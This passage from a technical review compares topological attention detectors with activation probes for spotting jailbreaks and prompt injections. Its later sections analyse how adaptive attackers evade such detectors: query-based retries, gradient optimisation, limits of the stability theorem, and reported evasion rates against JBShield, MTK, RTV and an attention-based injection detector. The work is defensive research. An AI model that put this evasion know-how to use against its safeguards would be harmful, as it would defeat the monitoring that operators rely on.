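where b and d are the births and deaths of the features, and α sets how much extra weight long-lived features get. The measure adds up the differences between the images and the texts over all dimensions:

loss = Σᵢ | Persᵢ(images) − Persᵢ(texts) |

This is one of the measures that usually change steadily as a batch includes more attacks. Vu and colleagues then calculated how the loss would change if each image's representation moved slightly, which gives every image its own topological features. They added these features to existing two-sample tests, which check statistically whether two batches come from the same source. This made the tests better at detecting adversarial batches while keeping the false alarm rate at around 5%.

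The features of an individual image still depend on the rest of its batch, and the test gives one result for the whole batch. If one input in a thousand is an attack, about 90% of batches of 100 contain no attacks, and most of the others contain just one. A batch test is better suited to detecting a sudden wave of attacks than isolated ones, and an operator would then need another method to find the inputs responsible.

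### What a fair comparison would require

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested an attention-topology detector and an activation probe on the same jailbreak prompts. Indirect comparisons give mixed results. In Kostenok and colleagues' experiment, topological features predicted BERT's errors better than hidden states did, but Pollano and colleagues' detector beat BERT's summary vector on only one of three sources. Neither experiment involved jailbreaks, and Fay and colleagues compared groups of prompts with single prompts.

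A direct comparison would run both methods on one safety-trained model, with the same training prompts and the same type of classifier. It should include jailbreaks that actually make the model produce forbidden output, because a failed attack may affect the model's internal activity differently from a successful one. The researchers would also have to decide what counts as a bad input, because the probes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic are designed to detect dangerous content however the user asks for it, while a topological detector is more likely to respond to the structure of a jailbreak.

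One way to separate these two abilities is to put harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates. A role-play prompt that asks for a bread recipe has nearly the same structure and length as one that asks for a forbidden recipe. A topological detector that recognizes only the template will fail to distinguish them. The benign set should also contain direct questions about sensitive subjects, which *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) calls pseudo-malicious prompts. Researchers should match the lengths of the benign and harmful prompts as closely as possible and report how well length alone separates them.

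Researchers comparing topological detectors with activation probes should test generalisation by keeping whole families of attacks out of the training data. For example, they could train both kinds of detector on role-play attacks and test them on persuasive prompts and optimised strings. They should also keep all variants of a template in the same set, either training or test.

The main result should be the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with the threshold set on separate data. This requires many more benign prompts than most studies have used. With 10,000 benign prompts, a 0.1% rate means ten false alarms, enough for a rough estimate.

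The test should also include simple attention statistics, since those used by SinkProbe usually did at least as well as a topological distance at detecting hallucinations. For prompt injection, the test could follow *BASIS* (2026), which measures how each head divides its attention between the instruction and the outside data, then trains a linear probe that selects a few heads. For jailbreaks, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) cites a detector by Siska and Sankaran that uses each head's attention to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model.

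Each detector in the test would help to rule out a different explanation:

| Detector | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Prompt length | The benign and harmful prompts are badly matched |
| Simple attention statistics | Attention reveals the attack without topology |
| Topological features | The shape of the attention graph carries a signal |
| Activation probe | The hidden activations carry a signal |
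| Probe plus attention statistics | Attention adds to the probe, if the score beats the probe's |
| Probe plus topological features | Topology adds to the probe, if the score beats the probe's |

The last two rows matter most to an operator who already has a probe. Topological features would be worth computing if they helped the probe catch more unseen attacks than the simple attention statistics did, and if the improvement justified the extra work of recovering the attention maps.

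## How well would these detectors hold against an attacker who knows them?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested a topological detector on attacks designed to evade it. This is a serious gap, because a detector that stops every attack in its creators' tests can still fail badly against someone who studies it. JBShield is an example from activation-based detection. It looks for traces of harmful and jailbreak-related concepts in a model's activations. Its creators tried attacks modified to evade it, and none succeeded on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) used a better attack against the same detector and model, and up to 53% of attempts succeeded.

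### What the attacker knows

Security researchers describe an attacker's knowledge and abilities in a threat model. Three cases matter here:

- An unaware attacker tries only to fool the language model.
- An attacker with query access can submit inputs and see whether the detector raises an alarm, but can't see how it works.
- An attacker with full knowledge has the model, the detector and its threshold, and can calculate how a change to the input would affect the score.

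To shape inputs that pass the detector, an adaptive attacker needs either query access to it or full knowledge of it. The main studies of topology and unusual inputs don't include an attacker with either.

| Study | Inputs | What the attack was meant to fool |
|---|---|---|
| Gebhart and Schrater | Altered images of digits | The image network |
| Perez and Reinauer | 89 edited film reviews | BERT |
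| Tang and colleagues | Film reviews with replaced words | BERT and two relatives |
| Pollano and colleagues | Text from other sources | Nothing, as there was no attacker |
| Tsai and colleagues | Prompts with ready-made prefixes | No detector |
| Fay and colleagues (activations) | Prompt injections and models with hidden backdoors | The language model |

The abstract of GraphShield, the jailbreak detector by Dong and colleagues, doesn't mention an adaptive attack either.

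An attacker can defeat a detector with a good detection rate just by querying it repeatedly. If a detector catches 95% of an attack's variants and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 variants has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Blocking the account after the first alarm cuts that chance to 5%, unless the attacker can open new accounts. The closest evidence comes from human testing of Anthropic's two-stage system, which found one serious vulnerability in a very large number of attempts.

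An attacker can more easily gain full knowledge of a detector that runs on BERT, because BERT's weights are public. Anyone can compute the same attention maps and would lack only the final classifier. A detector that uses the maps of a closed commercial model is harder to copy, because outsiders can't see those maps.

### What the stability theorem guarantees

The stability theorem is the formal version of the guarantee that Voronkova and colleagues count among the advantages of persistence diagrams. Take two attention maps over the same tokens, with distances d and d′, and let D and D′ be their diagrams in any one dimension. Then

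bottleneck distance(D, D′) ≤ max over i, j of | dᵢⱼ − d′ᵢⱼ |

The proof starts by giving each triangle a value equal to the length of its longest side. If no link changes by more than ε, no triangle's value does either. A general theorem, which *Time-inhomogeneous diffusion geometry and topology* (2022) describes as seminal, then implies that the diagram moves by no more than the largest of these changes. *Stable and Discriminative Topological Graph Analysis* (2020) uses this argument for graphs with the same points. The argument doesn't require ordinary distances, so it also works for the pseudo-distances of an attention graph.

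In the four-token map from the pipeline explanation, a loop appears at 0.6 and ends at 0.8. Suppose an edit moves 0.1 of token d's attention from a to b. The links ad and bd then both appear at 0.7, instead of at 0.6 and 0.8. The ring now closes and fills at the same moment, so the loop vanishes. No distance changes by more than 0.1, and the bottleneck distance is exactly 0.1 because the loop's dot was that far from the diagonal. The component bars stay the same.

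A detector that sets a threshold on bar length has a limited guarantee against an attacker who knows it. Suppose it flags any text whose component bars in one head have an average length above 0.45, and an attack scores 0.55. To pass, the attacker must change at least one attention weight in that head by 0.1 or more.

But attackers change words, and a small change in the text can cause a large change in attention. In the earlier softmax example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 became weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a new word raises the middle score from 1 to 3, the weights become 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. The middle weight has risen by 0.46, so the theorem doesn't rule out the loss of a loop with a lifetime of up to 0.92. To protect against word changes, a detector would also need a limit on how much an edit can change the attention maps, which the theorem doesn't provide.

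The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the diagram changes when the attention map does. If tokens a and b swap places in the four-token graph, the distance from a to c falls from 0.9 to 0.4, but the diagram stays the same. An input whose attention map is close to that of ordinary text also has a similar diagram. For example, if every weight in a malicious prompt's map is within 0.02 of the matching weight in a harmless prompt's map, their diagrams can't differ by more than 0.02.

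Most jailbreaks and injections add tokens, so this form of the theorem doesn't cover them. *Persistent Entropy for Separating Topological Features from Noise in Vietoris-Rips Complexes* (2017) gives a version for two sets of different sizes. It matches each point in one set with a point in the other and measures how much the matching changes the distances. If the attacker adds one token, two tokens in the longer text must match the same token in the shorter one, and the limit is at least the distance between those two. In a head where no two tokens are closer than 0.8, one added token raises the limit to at least 0.8, which rules out almost nothing.

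In a causal model, earlier tokens can't attend to text added at the end, so the attention map of the original prompt doesn't change. The diagram can change only through the links the new tokens add.

### Gradients and persistence diagrams

An attacker with full knowledge of the detector will usually want the gradients of its score. The births and deaths in persistent homology are differentiable almost everywhere, because each is the length of one particular link, so the method can have useful gradients even though it may look too complicated for them.

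In the four-token example, the component bars add up to 1.2. Raising the a-to-b weight by 0.01 shortens the first bar and lowers the total to 1.19. A slight change in the a-to-c weight has no effect, because that link isn't in the spanning tree. The gradient of the total is −1 for the weights that set the tree's link lengths and 0 for all the others. It is undefined only at ties, such as when two links have equal lengths and either could join the tree. Vu and colleagues' batch tests for images already rely on gradients of this kind.

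Some topological features, such as Betti numbers and counts of links at a fixed cut-off, lack useful gradients because they stay constant under small changes and then jump. This makes an attack harder to optimise, but the same is true of any detector that counts things. An attacker can also optimise a smoother quantity that tends to move with the count. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, note that defences for image models often failed soon after publication because their creators had not tested them properly against adaptive attacks.

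The time needed to compute the diagrams may be a bigger obstacle for the attacker. Optimised attacks typically test thousands of candidate texts, and computing a diagram from a construction with filled triangles takes far longer than the model's own prediction. A detector that uses only connected components would slow the attacker much less.

### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Researchers have run adaptive tests on detectors that use activations, and two of the better results come from methods that combine information from several layers. One is Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. It uses distances between prompts but no persistent homology:

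1. The detector stores the activations of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts at every layer. None of them is a jailbreak.
2. For a new prompt, it takes the last token's vector at each layer and sorts the stored prompts from nearest to furthest.
3. It records where the nearest benign prompts come in that order. If the three closest prompts are malicious and the fourth is benign, the nearest benign prompt has rank 4. MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest.
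4. The ranks from all the layers form a sequence. An anomaly detector trained only on benign sequences flags unusual ones.

Benign prompts should have low ranks throughout. Jailbreaks tend to start near the malicious prompts and move towards the benign ones in later layers, sometimes switching back and forth.

In the test, the attacker had full access to the model and the detector. The last row of the table shows the average results for four other detectors that use activations or gradients, each tested against an attack designed for it.

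| | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attacks caught by MTK | 76% | 85% |
| Attacks that work and escape MTK | 17% | 13% |
| Attacks that work and escape the other detectors | 60% | 88% |

On Llama-2, the strongest adaptive attack reduced the detection rate from 95% in ordinary tests to 76%. The paper's headline figures of 95% and 85% make this loss look smaller, because the 85% is the rate for Vicuna and also the average for Llama-2 over 27 versions of the attack. A real attacker would use the best version. Still, the share of attacks that both worked and escaped detection was never above 19% in any version.

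Multiplying the attack's success rate by the share of attacks that MTK missed gives the share that both worked and escaped detection. The calculation is exact only if MTK catches successful and failed attacks at the same rate. On Llama-2, 72% of attacks worked and MTK missed 24%, which gives 17%. If every attack that MTK missed also worked, the true share would be 24%.

The sample may also be small. The paper describes a test set with 500 attacks, but all nine detection rates it gives for the strongest type of attack on Llama-2 are multiples of 1/21. If each rate comes from 21 prompts, then 76% is 16 out of 21, and the true rate could be between about 53% and 92%.

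The paper attributes part of MTK's robustness to its use of ranks, which have no useful gradient, so the attacker had to optimise an approximation. A topological detector that uses bar lengths would not have this protection.

### Representation Trajectory Verification

After defeating JBShield, Derya and Sunar built a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It relies on the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Earlier research found that suppressing this one direction can stop a model from refusing.

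RTV measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. It measures this at three layers for each of the last five tokens, and the 15 results form a fingerprint. RTV then computes the Mahalanobis distance, which Pollano and colleagues used on topological features, from the fingerprint to a group of harmless prompts and to a group of openly harmful ones. It flags a prompt if its fingerprint is far from both groups. Openly harmful prompts can pass because the model should refuse them on its own.

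RTV caught all 164 of the jailbreaks designed to beat JBShield at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 81% of them at a rate of 1%. Derya and Sunar then gave the attacker full knowledge of RTV, including its threshold. The best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts and took about 515 optimisation steps per prompt, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. That is about 7,400 steps per successful jailbreak, roughly 100 times the 74 needed against JBShield.

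Derya and Sunar explain this by a conflict between the attacker's two goals. To get an answer, the attack has to suppress the refusal signal, but to pass RTV it has to keep the fingerprint of a harmless prompt, and these goals require shifting the same activations in opposite directions. About 95% of the attacks overcame the model's refusal, but very few of them also passed the detector.

The result covers only Llama-3-8B, and with roughly 100 prompts per attack, the true success rate could be between about 3% and 14%. Most attempts used nearly all of their 600 allowed steps, so an attacker who ran more steps might do better. The test also didn't include attackers who can change a model's input vectors directly instead of choosing words, a method that has defeated other activation detectors.

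An attacker may not need to adapt to the detector. RTV caught only 58% of the jailbreaks from PAIR, an existing method in which a language model rewrites a request until it works. PAIR's prompts read like normal text, and their fingerprints resemble those of harmless prompts. The 7% success rate applies only to one family of adaptive attacks, and RTV may be most vulnerable to an attack designed without it in mind. Topological detectors could have the same problem, because a fluent jailbreak can have the sentence structure of an ordinary request.

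### Would normal-looking attention stop the attack from working?

The best argument for topological detectors is that they can examine every head in every layer. An attacker would have to keep the persistence diagrams of all those heads within their normal ranges while still making the model misbehave. Each head adds a condition that rules out some texts that would otherwise work, so evasion should take longer even if it remains possible.

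Experiments on other detectors suggest that using more layers helps. *SpectralGuard* (2026) protects state-space models, which use a running memory instead of attention. When it monitored one layer, an adaptive attacker reduced its F1 score from 0.62 to 0.37. A version that monitored 24 layers scored 0.84 against an attacker who knew about all of them, though the two attacks were different. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* combines probes from a few layers chosen to complement one another. Its detector stayed above 94% accuracy against prompts from an attacker with full access to it, while ordinary moderation fell below 70%.

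*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* found heads that stayed responsive to harm, but this is weaker evidence. The attackers had no reason to suppress these heads, since no detector was using them. An attacker who knew a detector used them might suppress them.

Counting every head can overstate the difficulty, because an attacker would need to control only the heads that affect the score. Perez and Reinauer's classifier needed just ten. In heads dominated by an attention sink, an attacker can also rearrange the rest of the attention without changing the diagram. Derya and Sunar similarly note that detectors that score thousands of raw activation values have still failed under adaptive attack. They credit RTV's robustness to the conflict between the attacker's goals, not to the number of values it checks.

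Nobody has shown that persistent homology creates such a conflict. *Spectral Guardrails*, a study of prompt injection (distinct from Noël's similarly titled work on tool calls), makes the strongest claim that one exists for attention graphs. It presents a proof that a successful injection must collapse the graph's algebraic connectivity, an eigenvalue that is zero when the graph is in separate pieces and small when only weak links hold it together. Its detector, which combines several measures from each layer, had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.99 on seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters.

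If the proof covers every injection that works, there is reason to hope that a topological detector would hold up too, because long component bars also indicate weak links between parts of a text. But algebraic connectivity, like a persistence diagram, doesn't depend on which token is which. The proof must therefore assume something about how injections rearrange attention, and an adaptive attacker would look for an injection that violates that assumption. The abstract doesn't mention a test against such an attacker.

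The only adaptive result for a detector that reads attention weights directly comes from Jia and colleagues, who designed attacks against Hung and colleagues' detector. That detector measures attention to the original instruction in selected heads. It had missed none of the injections on one benchmark, but it missed 66% to 96% under the new attacks. A topological detector might be harder to evade because it would use more heads and more features of each map, or easier because it would discard the information about which tokens form the instruction.
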